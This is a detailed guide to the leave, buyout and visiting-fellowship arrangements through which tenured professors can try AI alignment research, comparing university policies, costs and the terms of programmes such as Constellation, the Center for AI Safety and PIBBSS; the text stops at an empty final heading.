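# Sabbaticals, Visiting Positions and Course Buyouts for Established Researchers Entering AI Alignment

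## How a professor can try another field and keep the right to return

AI alignment is research on making AI systems, including very capable ones, do what their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also covers testing for dangerous abilities and protecting against misuse. Some people who take up alignment are already established researchers, meaning that they have a permanent or senior post, such as a professorship, and a research record in another field, such as statistics, neuroscience or a different part of computer science. That other field is their home field.

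A professor can try alignment without resigning. Universities let professors leave for a term or a year and come back, and outside organisations have several ways to take them on temporarily or pay for part of their time. Career risk, income and the return itself are still worries. Colleagues and funders in the home field judge professors by their work in that field, so those who change subject may lose citations as well as time. The stay may pay less than the post, or nothing. The return depends on what the university has promised about the post and on what happens to the research group while the professor is away.

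### The arrangements

To spend a term on alignment, a professor needs the university to release some of their time and a host to offer them a place to work. Sabbaticals, unpaid leave and course buyouts free up the time. Most visiting positions, secondments and part-time affiliations offer a place to work but still require some form of release from the university.

A sabbatical is periodic leave from teaching, fully or partly paid by the university, after which the researcher returns. At the University of Cambridge, staff on sabbatical must use the time for study and may not teach, examine or do administration. During unpaid leave, the university keeps the post open. *Faculty Leave*, a guide for staff at the University of Texas at Austin, gives the example of a professor who serves as a visitor at another institution and is paid directly by it.

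A course buyout is a payment to the university that releases a professor from teaching a course, so that the time can go to research. At UT Austin, part of the professor's salary moves from the department's teaching budget to another account that the university administers, such as a research grant. The professor stays on the payroll at the same fraction of a full-time post and keeps their other duties. UT Austin's *Faculty Development Leave (FDL) Guidelines* (2025), which govern sabbaticals in its College of Liberal Arts, distinguish a sabbatical, which frees the professor from all normal university obligations, from a release from every course, which leaves the rest of the job in place. The difference is considerable for someone trying to learn a new field, because committee meetings and student advising can break up a week almost as much as lectures do.

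A visiting position is a fixed stay at another organisation while the home post continues. A residency is similar, a fixed-term and usually salaried post at a research centre for work that the holder largely directs. In a secondment, an employer lends an employee to another organisation for a set period while keeping them employed. Cambridge uses the word more narrowly, for leave that another institution requests for administrative or organisational reasons. A Cambridge lecturer seeking a research stay would more naturally apply for "leave for academic purposes", which has similar financial terms.

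A part-time affiliation is a continuing role at a second organisation alongside the university post. It can take a day a week on top of a full-time job or replace part of that job. Under UT Austin's *External Appointments for Tenured Faculty*, a professor keeps between 20% and 80% of the university post and fills the rest with an approved outside job.

| Arrangement | Who pays the researcher | How long | Is teaching covered? | Is the post kept? |
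|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabbatical | The university, in whole or part; a grant may add to it | A term to a year | Yes, by the department | Yes, often with a duty to return |
| Unpaid leave | The host, a fellowship or the researcher's own savings | Up to a year, sometimes longer | Yes, once the department has arranged cover | Yes |
| Course buyout | The university, which charges part of the salary to a grant | As long as the money releases courses | Yes, but other duties continue | Yes, with no change of status |
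| Visiting position or residency | The host, a funder or the home university | A fixed stay, from a summer to a year or more | Only if the researcher also has leave or a buyout | Yes, if the leave covers the whole stay |
| Secondment | Normally the borrowing organisation | A set period | Yes, often out of the salary that the university saves | Yes |
| Part-time affiliation | Each organisation for its share of the time | Continuing; up to two years at a time under UT Austin's scheme | Only as far as the university post shrinks | Yes, in full or at a reduced fraction |

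### What the universities allow

The options open to a professor vary widely by employer. Texas sets outer limits for its public universities in a 1971 law, since amended. They may grant "faculty development leave", the state's name for a sabbatical, after two consecutive academic years of service. The leave can last one academic year at half the regular salary or half an academic year at full salary.

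UT Austin's own programme is stricter than the statute. Under its *Faculty Development Leave*, an applicant needs tenure (a permanent post, which follows a probationary period) and six full academic years of full-time service without another such leave. Applicants can choose one semester away full-time or two semesters half-time, but not a whole year away at half pay, which the statute permits. The law, business and medical schools do not take part.

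The University of Toronto's *Research and Study Leave* (2026) offers better terms after the same six years, either twelve months at 87.5% of salary or six months at full salary. The twelve-month rate rises to 90% for the first leave after a successful tenure review. Staff who have already had one of these leaves can also apply for six months at 87.5% after every three years, if the department's teaching allows it. The University of Waterloo has a comparable option of six months at 85% after three years.

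British universities grant sabbaticals by the term. Under the University of Cambridge's *Sabbatical leave* rules, staff in eligible posts earn one term of leave on full pay for every six terms served, up to three terms of leave. Since an academic year has three terms, a lecturer could take one term off after two years or a whole year after six. One department at the University of Oxford has the same rate and disregards service beyond 18 terms, which also limits accrued leave to a year. Under the British system, a professor can try alignment for a single term on full pay without using up leave that took six years to earn.

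None of this leave is automatic. Texas law allows at most 6% of an institution's faculty to be on leave at once, and UT Austin applies the cap to each college, so a college with 300 tenured and tenure-track staff could send 18 in a year. In Liberal Arts, department chairs rank their applicants and say how many people the teaching programme can spare. The committee then considers the quality of the proposal and any recent course releases or other leaves, so a professor who has just used a grant to buy out two courses may find a sabbatical harder to get.

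Changing fields can make leave harder to get. At Toronto, the head of department should respect the applicant's academic freedom to choose a topic, and expects to approve most requests. But the head can consider refusing if the proposal is poorly formulated, or if the applicant's research record suggests that the project may not produce a scholarly result. Someone with twenty years in condensed-matter physics and no papers on machine learning could raise that doubt. UT Austin asks for a record of continuing excellence, as defined by the applicant's own college, and an account of how the leave will benefit the department. It also requires a letter of invitation if another organisation will host the applicant. In practice, the applicant has to persuade colleagues in the home field, who may know little about alignment, and naming a host probably helps.

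Application deadlines also limit when a professor can take leave. UT Austin took applications between 2 September and 1 October 2025 for leave in the following academic year. Toronto's deadline is 31 October of the preceding academic year. A professor who hears in November of an opening for the next autumn has missed both deadlines. Toronto will consider requests outside the six-year cycle if they are based on an academic opportunity, and it then adjusts the wait for the next leave.

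#### Coming back, or paying

After a development leave, a professor at UT Austin must work there for the following fall and spring terms or repay the whole cost of the leave, including benefits. The University of Waterloo expects professors to return to their duties for at least a year after a sabbatical or any other leave. These rules protect the university's investment and give the professor a definite place in the next year's teaching plan. However, a professor who decides to move to alignment permanently must first return for a year or find a new employer willing to cover the repayment.

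#### Unpaid leave

Unpaid leave avoids the six-year wait, but universities limit it in other ways. UT Austin grants up to one academic year in most circumstances, if the department recommends it and can staff the classes. A second consecutive year requires a special reason, which can be health, continued graduate study, or public service or another activity that brings credit to the university and makes the person more useful to it afterwards. A second year at a government institute would seem to fit that last description, but approval is less certain for a second year at an AI company.

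The University of Texas System's *Leave Policies* limits a first leave to twelve months and allows a third consecutive year only in very unusual circumstances and with approval from the system's central administration. After one year back on duty, the professor may apply again. UT Austin sets no limit on the number of separate leaves, though a chair or dean may. Under these rules, a professor could alternate a year at a research centre with a year at home if the department were willing.

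Funding conditions are stricter in England. Cambridge normally grants unpaid leave for academic purposes only if the person receives a salary from another source, so an unpaid year of independent reading would not ordinarily qualify. UT Austin, by comparison, lets a professor live on personal funds. The Cambridge department can spend what it saves on replacement teaching. If a funding body will reimburse the salary or the cost of cover, the person can stay on the Cambridge payroll. The University of Oxford's *Academic Unpaid Leave* policy, for its social sciences division, also limits leave to twelve months. Any extension is exceptional and uses up sabbatical the person has already earned. The college, often a second employer at Oxford, must consent where it has a stake. Oxford's *guidelines for leave for academic staff* advise early notice because leave may be refused if a firm offer comes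 at very short notice.

#### Working for somebody else

UT Austin's *Outside Professional Activities* allows full-time staff to spend an average of eight hours a week, or 32 hours a month, on outside professional work. Over a nine-month teaching year, that makes 288 hours, or about seven working weeks. This is enough time to advise a project or co-supervise someone else's, but hardly enough to learn a field. Visiting, honorary, adjunct and affiliate positions all need advance approval, even if unpaid. The university also warns staff that contract terms on intellectual property, confidentiality and the affiliation listed on papers often conflict with its policies, and an AI company could well ask for all three.

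A professor who wants to work elsewhere for more than a day a week needs a different arrangement. UT Austin's *External Employment Guidelines for Tenured Faculty* describes three options: academic leave without pay, consulting within the 20% limit, and the external appointment, which took effect in May 2025. To qualify for an external appointment, a professor needs tenure, three consecutive years on UT Austin's faculty and satisfactory annual reviews. Each approval lasts up to two years and can be renewed up to a maximum that depends on how much of the university post the professor has kept. After that, the professor must return full-time for two years, permanently reduce the tenured post, resign from it or move to a non-tenured track.

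Texas law also restricts how a professor on sabbatical may be paid, and the form of the payment matters more than the amount. The professor may accept a grant for study, research or travel from a university, a foundation, a government agency or "any business enterprise", but may accept employment from anyone else only if the governing board finds this to be in the public interest and expressly approves it. So an alignment funder, or even an AI company, can top up a half-pay sabbatical with a research grant, but a salaried residency at the same organisation needs the board's approval. Programmes that want American professors on sabbatical would do well to offer both grants and salaried residencies.

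#### Clocks and students

The tenure clock counts the probationary years before a permanent post. At UT Austin, any unpaid leave during a fall or spring semester stops the clock for the full academic year, so an assistant professor who takes leave loses no probationary time but gets a tenure decision later. The clock does not matter to most established researchers, because they already have tenure.

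If an award releases a Toronto professor from all teaching for an academic year, that year does not count towards the next sabbatical. Toronto makes an exception for prestigious fellowships, which can earn up to two years' credit. To qualify, a fellowship must be highly competitive, be known to be so, and be worth roughly the professor's salary or the cost of a full-time replacement. A new alignment fellowship might easily meet the financial requirement but fail on reputation because the Provost's Office has not heard of it. If a buyout covers only some of a professor's courses, the year still counts towards the next sabbatical. Cambridge lets staff on secondment keep the sabbatical entitlement they have earned.

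Doctoral students have to continue their work while their supervisor is away learning another field. UT Austin addresses this most explicitly in its rules for external appointments. The professor must write a mentoring plan for every student and postdoctoral researcher, which that person, the chair and the dean all sign. Waterloo's sabbatical application includes a form on graduate supervision. UT Austin also tells anyone who leads a funded project to ask the funding agency what should happen to the grant during an unpaid absence. It is best to settle this early, since the grant may be paying the students. A signed plan ensures that students know the arrangements, but it cannot make a supervisor whose interests have moved to alignment as useful to a thesis on protein folding as before. University rules perhaps help least with this part of a professor's return.

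### What a year away does to income

The sums below assume a professor with a nine-month salary of $180,000. Many American universities employ professors on nine-month contracts, which cover the teaching year but not the summer. The salary is a round number chosen to simplify the arithmetic, not an average, and the sums scale with it.

A full year at half pay, the formula in the Texas statute, pays $90,000 and leaves a salary gap of $90,000. A full year of unpaid leave leaves a gap of $180,000, plus whatever the employer normally contributes to health insurance and pensions. Every 10% of salary in employer contributions adds $18,000 to that gap. The Texas statute also keeps a professor on development leave in the retirement system and the benefit programmes, whereas staff going on unpaid leave have to ask the university what they will lose.

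One semester of leave at full pay leaves no gap in salary, but a UT Austin professor who then fails to return owes the university $90,000 plus the cost of benefits. At Toronto's rates, a professor with the same annual salary would lose $22,500 over a twelve-month leave, or $18,000 if it were the first leave after tenure. On request, Toronto will spread the $22,500 loss over two years, paying 93.75% of salary in the year away and the year after, or $11,250 less each year. A Cambridge academic with three terms of leave saved up would lose nothing. A year of alignment research can therefore cost a professor anything from zero to more than a full salary before any outside funding.

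Summer is the cheapest time to begin. UT Austin does not require nine-month staff to request leave between 16 May and 15 August, so a funder could pay for two summer months without involving a sabbatical committee. At this salary, that would cost $40,000, or $20,000 a month. Professors who usually pay themselves in the summer from grants in their home field may not be able to use those grants for alignment work, in which case the $40,000 would only replace their usual summer income.

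Under a part-time appointment, the university would pay the professor in proportion to the share of the post they keep. That is $90,000 a year at half-time, $36,000 at the permitted minimum of 20%, and $144,000 at the maximum of 80%. The outside employer would pay for the rest of the professor's time, so total pay could rise or fall depending on the employer.

### Whether senior people are worth recruiting

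The main argument for paying these sums is that professors can provide research leadership. In a young field, people can learn to run experiments sooner than they can learn to choose problems, supervise others and recognise when a result will not hold up. Professors have practised all three for years. If alignment has more capable juniors than people able to direct them, one good professor raises the output of several others, which a one-for-one comparison of salaries misses. This argument depends heavily on that shortage existing. It also assumes that leadership transfers between fields, but it could just as well be tied to a subject, so that a superb judge of problems in number theory has only average judgement about language models.

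The other argument is that these researchers bring knowledge with some bearing on alignment. Statisticians know how measurements go wrong, neuroscientists have long tried to infer what a complicated system is doing from partial recordings of its activity, and economists study agents whose interests differ from their employers'. A funder could get part of this benefit by inviting such people to a workshop, so a sabbatical makes sense mainly when the knowledge needs months of adaptation before it is useful.

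But senior people are expensive. The $180,000 that replaces one professor's salary for a year would support three junior researchers at an assumed $60,000 each. Professors also have less uninterrupted time to learn the field. A paid semester lasts about four and a half months, so a professor who spends the first three on the literature and tools has about six weeks left for research. A doctoral student can work on a subject for several years without interruption, while a Toronto professor who spends every twelve-month sabbatical on alignment, and no other time, gives it one year in seven.

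The objection about time is the most serious, and its force depends on what the professor does after the leave. A senior visitor will usually write too little in a single semester to justify the cost. But the duty to return can benefit the field, because it sends the visitor back to a department with doctoral places, a teaching programme and a vote on appointments. A professor who sets two students to work on alignment after returning contributes more than the semester's work, while the field gains little if the professor just resumes the old grant.

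## Visiting programmes, judged by their published terms

A professor who has arranged leave still has to find a host. Three organisations run the main programmes open to professors: Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, California; the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco; and PIBBSS, which recruits scientists from other disciplines into AI safety. Their published terms are good evidence of what a stay involves, what it pays and whom it is meant for, but cannot show whether it changes what a professor works on afterwards.

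### Constellation: housing and a desk, but no stipend

Constellation is essentially a large shared office, where more than 100 people from dozens of AI safety organisations work each week. In late 2023 it invited around 20 researchers to continue their own work there from 8 January to 1 March 2024. It paid for their travel and housing, but offered stipends only through a parallel scheme, the Astra Fellowship, which paired about 20 other people with experienced advisers. Applications closed on 17 November, about seven weeks before the start. Since most universities teach in January and February, a professor would have needed a term's leave for a stay of less than eight weeks.

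The current version, Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship*, is longer. It lasts three to six months, and a new cohort starts each quarter. Constellation covers travel, housing in Berkeley, an office and weekday lunches and dinners, but again pays no stipend. It expects fellows to be on site at least three days a week on average and does not accept remote participants. Fellows otherwise set their own hours, and no activity is compulsory. They can arrive late or leave early if they are present for most of the programme. They can spend no more than six months there in any two years.

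These terms suit a one-semester sabbatical rather well. The professor's salary continues, free housing spares them a second rent, and they have two days a week left for doctoral students at home. A professor with a full year of leave would have to spend at least half of it elsewhere. A course buyout would rarely be enough, because anyone who still has committee meetings in another city cannot be in Berkeley three days a week. Unpaid leave fits worst. Cambridge usually requires a salary from elsewhere, and free housing would not meet that condition.

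In an earlier call for applications, Constellation described its ideal candidate as someone who already had funding and either a mentor or enough experience to direct their own work. Applicants without funding can say so, and Constellation may then arrange a paid residency or help them find money elsewhere. That possibility is too uncertain for a professor to rely on in a leave application.

Timing is also a problem. Constellation's *Visiting Fellows*, an older description of the programme, gives a deadline of 13 June for a cohort starting in September 2025. The sabbatical deadlines at Toronto and UT Austin fall about eight months before that, so a professor at either university would have to commit to the leave before applying for the fellowship. A professor at UT Austin would also lack the host's invitation that the university asks for. Constellation could easily remove this obstacle by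 making early, conditional offers to applicants with teaching posts.

#### Whether the salaried Residency still exists

Constellation has also offered a position closer to what a professor on a year's unpaid leave would need. Its *Advancing AI safety collaboration, talent, and insight* describes the Constellation Residency, a year-long salaried position in which experienced researchers, engineers, entrepreneurs and other professionals choose their own work. That description was still online in May 2026, but it is probably out of date. It lists Astra among past programmes, although Constellation had an Astra cohort in spring 2026. By April, the menu on Constellation's website listed Astra, the Visiting Fellowship and an incubator for new organisations, but not the Residency.

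By November 2026 the Residency's old web address redirected to Constellation's *Programs* page, which does not list it either. The page lists a Generator Residency, but that is a three-month programme for "AI safety generalists" and does not replace a salaried research year. Constellation still mentions residents among the people visiting fellows will meet, so most likely it has stopped taking open applications for the Residency but still makes individual arrangements. A professor would have to write and ask, with no published salary or deadline to plan around.

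### The Center for AI Safety: fellowships for particular disciplines

The Center for AI Safety designed its AI and Society Fellowship for scholars in economics, law, international relations and adjacent disciplines, and did not require previous AI research. Fellows choose their own questions about how advanced AI may change economies, legal systems and relations between states. Most of this work is AI governance, so for alignment itself the fellowship is mainly useful as a model of how to host professors.

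The Center for AI Safety's *AI and Society Fellowship* (2026) advertised a $25,000 stipend for a stay in San Francisco from 1 June to 21 August 2026. Full, associate and assistant professors, doctoral students and others with equivalent research experience could apply. The Center paid for flights and for lunch and dinner at the office, but fellows had to find their own housing and pay for it from the stipend unless they could show exceptional need. The Center would arrange J-1 exchange-visitor visas, through an outside sponsor, for fellows without permission to work in the United States.

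Because the fellowship runs in summer, university leave rules barely affect it. At UT Austin, only its last working week falls outside the summer period in which nine-month staff need no permission. The Center planned to inform applicants by mid-April, which would be too late for an autumn sabbatical but is tolerable for a summer fellowship because it leaves six weeks to make arrangements.

Twelve weeks is short for someone new to a subject, so the Center asked for a project proposal at the outset and only initial results by the end. Fellows would present these results to each other and to invited academics at a closing workshop. The Center preferred applicants who had already thought about how AI affects their discipline. Fellows could also produce a lecture series or a course for others in their field. The course may be the best choice for a professor who must return to their home university,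 because they can teach it there the following year.

At least one faculty member took part. The University of Georgia School of Law announced in *Turner, Christian* that the Center had selected Turner, an associate professor at the school. He had already travelled to Tbilisi that year to train university staff in AI and help with a policy on its use.

#### The philosophers of 2023

The model for this programme was a longer fellowship for philosophers. *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) offered doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers a $60,000 grant, a housing stipend and payment of student fees for a stay from January to August 2023. In the discussion under the announcement, the organisers explained that the work was full-time for seven months and that fellows would have to pursue any unrelated research in their free time. On these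 terms, a professor with papers under review in the home field would have to put them off or work on them in the evenings.

At least three fellows nevertheless held faculty posts during the programme. The Center for AI Safety's pages *Cameron Kirk-Giannini* and *Nathaniel Sharadin* list them as assistant professors at Rutgers University–Newark and the University of Hong Kong respectively. A draft that Kirk-Giannini posted online during the fellowship describes his co-author Simon Goldstein, also a fellow, as an associate professor at the Dianoia Institute of Philosophy, part of Australian Catholic University. Nick Laskowski may have been a fourth. According to *Nick Laskowski*, a profile by MINT, a research group with which he is affiliated, he spent six months in residence in spring 2023 and is now an assistant professor at the University of Maryland, but he may have taken up that post after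 his residency.

Other fellows were at earlier stages. MINT's *Jacqueline Harding* describes a doctoral student at Stanford. The University of Oxford's *Elliott Thornley* describes a philosopher who finished his doctorate in 2022 and moved from the fellowship to a postdoctoral post at Oxford. The advertised audience was therefore a poor guide to who attended, though Goldstein is the only one of these fellows clearly above the probationary rank. Assistant professors risk more by changing subject because they usually don't yet have tenure, although they also have less of an established reputation to lose.

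The University of Hong Kong listed Sharadin as an assistant professor while he was a fellow, so keeping the home post was evidently possible. A right to return, however, depends on the department surviving. The Dianoia Institute, where Goldstein had worked, has since closed, and MINT's *J. Dimitri Gallow*, a profile of another fellow who had worked there, calls it "the late Dianoia Institute". Lawfare's *Simon Goldstein* lists him as an associate professor at the University of Hong Kong, with AI safety first among his research interests, so his change of subject did not prevent another university from hiring him at the same rank.

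The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* reports that the fellows wrote eighteen original papers, on topics including interpretability (working out what goes on inside an AI system) and corrigibility (whether a system accepts correction and shutdown). The Center later raised the count to more than 25 and added a forthcoming book with Oxford University Press. Several papers appeared in journals that philosophers read, including *Inquiry* (Sharadin), the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (Harding) and *AI & Society* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini). Sharadin also continued some of the work at his own university, where he set up a workshop on AI benchmarks for March 2024.

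Publishing in such journals reduces the career risk, because a philosophy department can count an article in *Inquiry* towards promotion whatever it thinks of AI safety. The fellowship also helped create a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety. Kirk-Giannini and Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, edited the issue, so it is better evidence of access to a respected journal than of independent approval.

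The cost is harder to establish. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) records a grant of $1,433,000, recommended by Open Philanthropy, then a large funder of AI safety work. The grant also supported a workshop on adversarial robustness (the ability of AI systems to withstand deliberate attempts to mislead them) and prizes for competitions at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Ten grants of $60,000 would take $600,000 of this before housing, staff and guest speakers. Dividing the whole sum by 25 papers gives about $57,000 each, but the workshop and prizes inflate that figure by an unknown amount. Some fellows would also have written other papers in those seven months anyway.

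The organisers had hoped to repeat the fellowship the following year if it went well. The Center launched the AI and Society Fellowship in 2026 and named the 2023 programme as its predecessor. Researchers who get a sabbatical every seven years will find it hard to time one to a programme that runs only once.

### PIBBSS: support for people who keep their post

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) was founded in 2021 and now calls itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt. It looks for researchers in subjects such as ecology, neuroscience, physics and law whose knowledge might apply to AI. Its main programme is a three-month fellowship. In summer 2026, it offered fellows $4,000 a month plus housing support in London. The next round, planned for Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, is mainly for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers.

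The affiliate posts are more relevant to a professor. In its first call for affiliates, PIBBSS offered $5,000 a month for full-time work over six months, with a possible extension to twelve. Affiliates could join part-time, and PIBBSS said it could support people who did not want to leave their current research positions. It asked only for a quarterly report, attendance at quarterly retreats and a commitment to the subject, but it wanted applicants who already had a strong grasp of AI risk and alignment.

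Later terms were better for newcomers. PrincInt's *Affiliate Program* raised the pay to between $6,000 and $10,000 a month, with more for exceptional candidates, and dropped the requirement for previous AI safety experience. Applicants needed deep expertise in their own area and a commitment to learning about the problem their expertise might help solve. PrincInt's *Connecting scientists with an AI safety use-inspiration* describes the programme as support for "established researchers". Of the programmes here, this one has the most suitable terms for a professor, but PrincInt is not actively enrolling new affiliates.

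PIBBSS has given an affiliate post to Fernando Rosas, a lecturer in informatics at the University of Sussex with more than 125 journal articles on complex systems. In a fundraising appeal, PIBBSS described him as an affiliate it was helping to move into AI safety. Two assistant professors took the shorter fellowship. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at Touro University, wrote a paper on using tort law, the law of compensation for harm, to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, and later joined PIBBSS's board. Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician, planned to direct his own students towards related projects after his stay. If he did so, his department gained the kind of benefit that would justify paying for a short visit.

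PIBBSS also pairs senior theorists with experienced machine-learning engineers, because it regards theorists' lack of practice with machine-learning experiments as a common obstacle. This could save a mathematician with a single semester much of the three months they might otherwise spend learning the tools. According to the appeal, an affiliate costs roughly $50,000 for six months, or a little over $8,000 a month.

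### Pay per month

The *Faculty Mini-Sabbatical Program* at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in California, is a useful benchmark from outside alignment. It pays visitors $15,000 a month, including $2,000 for housing, for one to three months. Only continuing faculty members can apply, and each needs a staff scientist at the laboratory as a sponsor. The laboratory intends the visits for exchanging knowledge and starting collaborations, not for funding a particular piece of research.

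The monthly figures below for the two Center for AI Safety fellowships come from dividing the total stipend by the length of the stay.

| Programme | Cash per month | Other support | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLNL mini-sabbatical | $15,000, including $2,000 for housing | Travel | 1–3 months |
| PrincInt affiliate post (not enrolling) | $6,000–10,000 for full-time work | Retreats, research support, sometimes an office | 6–12 months |
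| AI and Society Fellowship, 2026 | About $9,300 | Flights, meals at the office | 12 weeks |
| Philosophy Fellowship, 2023 | About $8,600 | Housing stipend | 7 months |
| Constellation Visiting Fellowship | None | Housing, travel, weekday meals | 3–6 months |

The example professor earns $20,000 a month during the teaching year. Livermore pays three-quarters of that, and the AI and Society Fellowship pays less than half. Junior people in alignment do not earn correspondingly less. Astra, which is for emerging researchers, pays $8,400 a month. Anthropic's four-month fellows programme requires no previous experience and pays $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month, which is more than Livermore pays a full professor.

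The Center for AI Safety pays doctoral students and full professors the same stipend. That is probably a large raise for a student but may be a pay cut for a professor, so a flat rate will tend to attract junior applicants even where senior ones are welcome. A funder that wanted more professors could instead offer to replace a fixed share of each applicant's salary.

How much the stipend matters depends on the kind of leave. A professor on a fully paid sabbatical doesn't need one, but benefits from Constellation's free housing. In summer, $25,000 is extra income for anyone on a nine-month contract without a grant to pay them. The stipend matters most during unpaid leave in term time, when nothing else replaces the salary. Academic institutions commonly support visitors in kind. Oxford's Ethics in AI Institute, for example, offers visiting fellows airfare, up to nine weeks of accommodation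 and £500 for networking.

For a Texas professor on sabbatical, the legal form of the money also matters. Livermore hires its visitors as employees, so the governing board would have to approve the stay. A fellowship stipend might count as a grant, though the professor should confirm this with the university before signing.

### Applicants who have not yet changed field

Constellation's Visiting Fellowship is open to "anyone working full-time on AI safety". Read literally, this excludes most of the established researchers who might want to try alignment, such as a statistician who spends nine-tenths of the week on clinical trials or a physicist who wants a semester in Berkeley to find out whether the subject suits them. A professor already on a sabbatical devoted to alignment might qualify, but would have had to start changing fields alone. Elsewhere, Constellation says it also accepts people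 working on something closely related and encourages those who are unsure to apply.

The five 2024 fellows whom Constellation profiled fit this pattern, and none was a professor in another field. They included the director of Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in machine learning, and a research scientist at MIT who worked on interpretability. Aishwarya Saxena, a lawyer with a background in nuclear and environmental law, perhaps came from the most distant field, but she too was working on AI policy.

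There is a reasonable case for the rule. Constellation provides no mentors, so fellows depend on conversations with the people around them, and someone who cannot yet follow those conversations will gain and contribute little. Desks and housing in Berkeley are also limited. However, a centre that admits only people already in the field can improve their work but is unlikely to bring in many new researchers.

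Constellation also offers short visits to "experienced professionals from other industries who are interested in contributing to the field". It has advertised intensive workshops of one or two days for experts moving into its focus areas, and has rented desks to individuals and teams whose work does not fit its other programmes. Constellation does not publish a length, stipend or application date for the short visits. They are too brief for research, but they let a professor find out, before using up a sabbatical, whether there is a problem worth spending a semester on and someone to discuss it with.

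Rosas entered in much this way. He told PIBBSS that when he first looked at AI, he had no idea how to begin the work he wanted to do, and that a retreat in March 2024 changed this. He became an affiliate within months. A professor could follow the same sequence by making a short visit in spring, naming the host in a leave application that autumn, and returning for a long stay the following year.

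### Who gives the testimonials

Rosas's account appears in an appeal for donations, and PIBBSS naturally chose someone for whom the retreat had worked. Constellation's testimonials have the same weakness. The people it quotes now work at OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley. Felix Binder describes the relevant kind of change, a move from cognitive science into AI safety, but he gives much of the credit to Astra, a programme for people at the start of their careers. Alex Mallen comes closest to saying that the Visiting Fellowship changed his career. He thinks that without it he would probably not have settled in the area or found his job at Redwood, at least not within the following year, though he was already doing interpretability research when he arrived.

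Constellation quotes nobody who spent a semester there and then returned to a professorship in statistics. Such a person may have started an alignment research group at their university or dropped the subject within a month. We would learn more about sabbaticals from either outcome than from another account by someone who stayed.

PrincInt reports 73 alumni "placed in government, AI safety labs, and universities", but does not compare this with the number of people who took part. Because many participants came from universities, the total could also include professors who returned to their old jobs and did no further work on alignment.

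## Course buyouts and paid time, judged by grant records

A course buyout lets professors stay at their own university and spend the hours freed from teaching on alignment, instead of going to Constellation or another host. Grant records and university price lists are good evidence of what a buyout costs and what the funder meant to pay for, but they rarely show how many hours the professor worked on alignment or what came of it. Funders also don't publish the applications they refuse, so outsiders cannot tell whether professors rarely apply for this money or are usually turned down.

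### How a buyout works

Under the University of Iowa's *College of Engineering Course Buyout Process Guidelines* (2025), a professor first talks to the head of department, who decides whether the department can still meet its teaching obligations. They agree on a semester and a price and enter both on a form. The grant then pays that amount of the professor's salary and benefits, and the department may spend some of what it saves on a visitor or an adjunct (a part-time teacher hired for a particular course).

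A professor who wants a course buyout has to start early. Syracuse University's *Faculty Course Buy Out Policy* requires the chair or dean to approve a grant-funded buyout before the professor sends the proposal to the funder. William & Mary, a university in Virginia, requires the request at least a full semester ahead, so a professor there who asks in October cannot be released from teaching before the following autumn.

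Most universities price a course buyout as a share of the professor's salary. Wake Forest University's *Guidelines for Course Buy-outs and Academic Year Research Salary* sets the rate at 10% per course. The University of Oregon's *Policy on Course Buyouts* (2024) sets a much higher rate for natural scientists than for everyone else in its College of Arts and Sciences, presumably because scientists teach fewer courses and each is a larger part of the job. The table applies these rates to the example professor on $180,000. Benefits are extra. A dean or provost can usually make exceptions to the limits.

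| University | Share of salary per course | Price at $180,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake Forest University | 10% | $18,000 | One course a semester must remain |
| University of Oregon, humanities and social sciences | One-ninth | $20,000 | Half the year's teaching |
| University of Iowa, engineering | 12.5% | $22,500 | The head of department decides |
| Syracuse University | 15% | $27,000 | Two courses a year |
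| University of Oregon, natural sciences | 20% | $36,000 | Half the year's teaching |

The funder pays more than these prices. At Iowa's rate, one course costs $22,500 in salary, or $29,250 with benefits, assuming they add 30%. The university also charges indirect costs, a percentage for buildings and administration. If that is 10% of salary and benefits, the total is $32,175.

A replacement teacher can cost much less. Johns Hopkins University's *Part-Time Lecturer*, a job advertisement for its engineering master's programmes for working professionals, offers $10,152 per section. A department that hired at that rate would keep about $19,000 of the $29,250. Wake Forest does not let outside sponsors pay only for the replacement, because it must report to the federal government how staff on outside grants spend their time. The sponsor must instead pay for a percentage of the professor's time.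 When the money comes from an internal university account, Wake Forest charges only the full cost of the replacement, so professors with discretionary research money may be able to free the same hours for far less.

Wake Forest estimates that a course takes about eight hours of work a week, or 120 hours (three full working weeks) over a fifteen-week semester. If a newcomer needs three months of full-time study, roughly 520 hours, a professor released from one course each semester would need more than four semesters to complete it.

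#### Why departments resist

Even when buyouts can leave a department with money to spare, much of its reluctance to grant them comes from the difficulty of scheduling courses. At Syracuse, the chair or dean must confirm that students can finish their degrees on time without the professor's usual teaching, and the dean must consider the combined effect of all the school's buyouts. An adjunct can probably take over introductory statistics, but there may be no one else to teach a graduate seminar in the professor's specialty. Iowa's department heads also consider the effect on other faculty.

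Limits on course releases are therefore tight. Wayne State University's *Course Buyout and Course Release Policy* normally allows one a year. Hobart and William Smith Colleges also normally allow one, and never more than two. In Canada, the University of Waterloo (2024) considers one externally funded release per academic year for its arts faculty.

Syracuse allows professors to buy out all their courses only in extraordinary circumstances, with the Provost's approval and at 80% of salary plus benefits. For the example professor, that costs $144,000 before benefits, and the professor still has committee work. A funder that wanted to free the same person for a whole year would do better to pay the missing half of salary during a half-pay sabbatical, which costs $90,000 and also frees the professor from committee work.

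Professors at Wake Forest must normally teach at least one course each semester, so they cannot buy out two courses in the same semester to free up an autumn. At Oregon, the usual rules on time away from campus still apply during a buyout.

Syracuse does not let professors pay for a course buyout from their own funds or from a stipend paid directly to them. A fellowship paid directly to a professor there could therefore fund a summer of alignment research but not a course buyout.

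A grant can also pay part of a professor's salary without reducing their teaching. Wake Forest then returns 60% of the salary money it saves to the professor's research account, and the professor can keep it for summer pay in later years. That might fund some alignment work in the summer, but it gives the professor no extra research time during term.

### Anqi Liu's buyout

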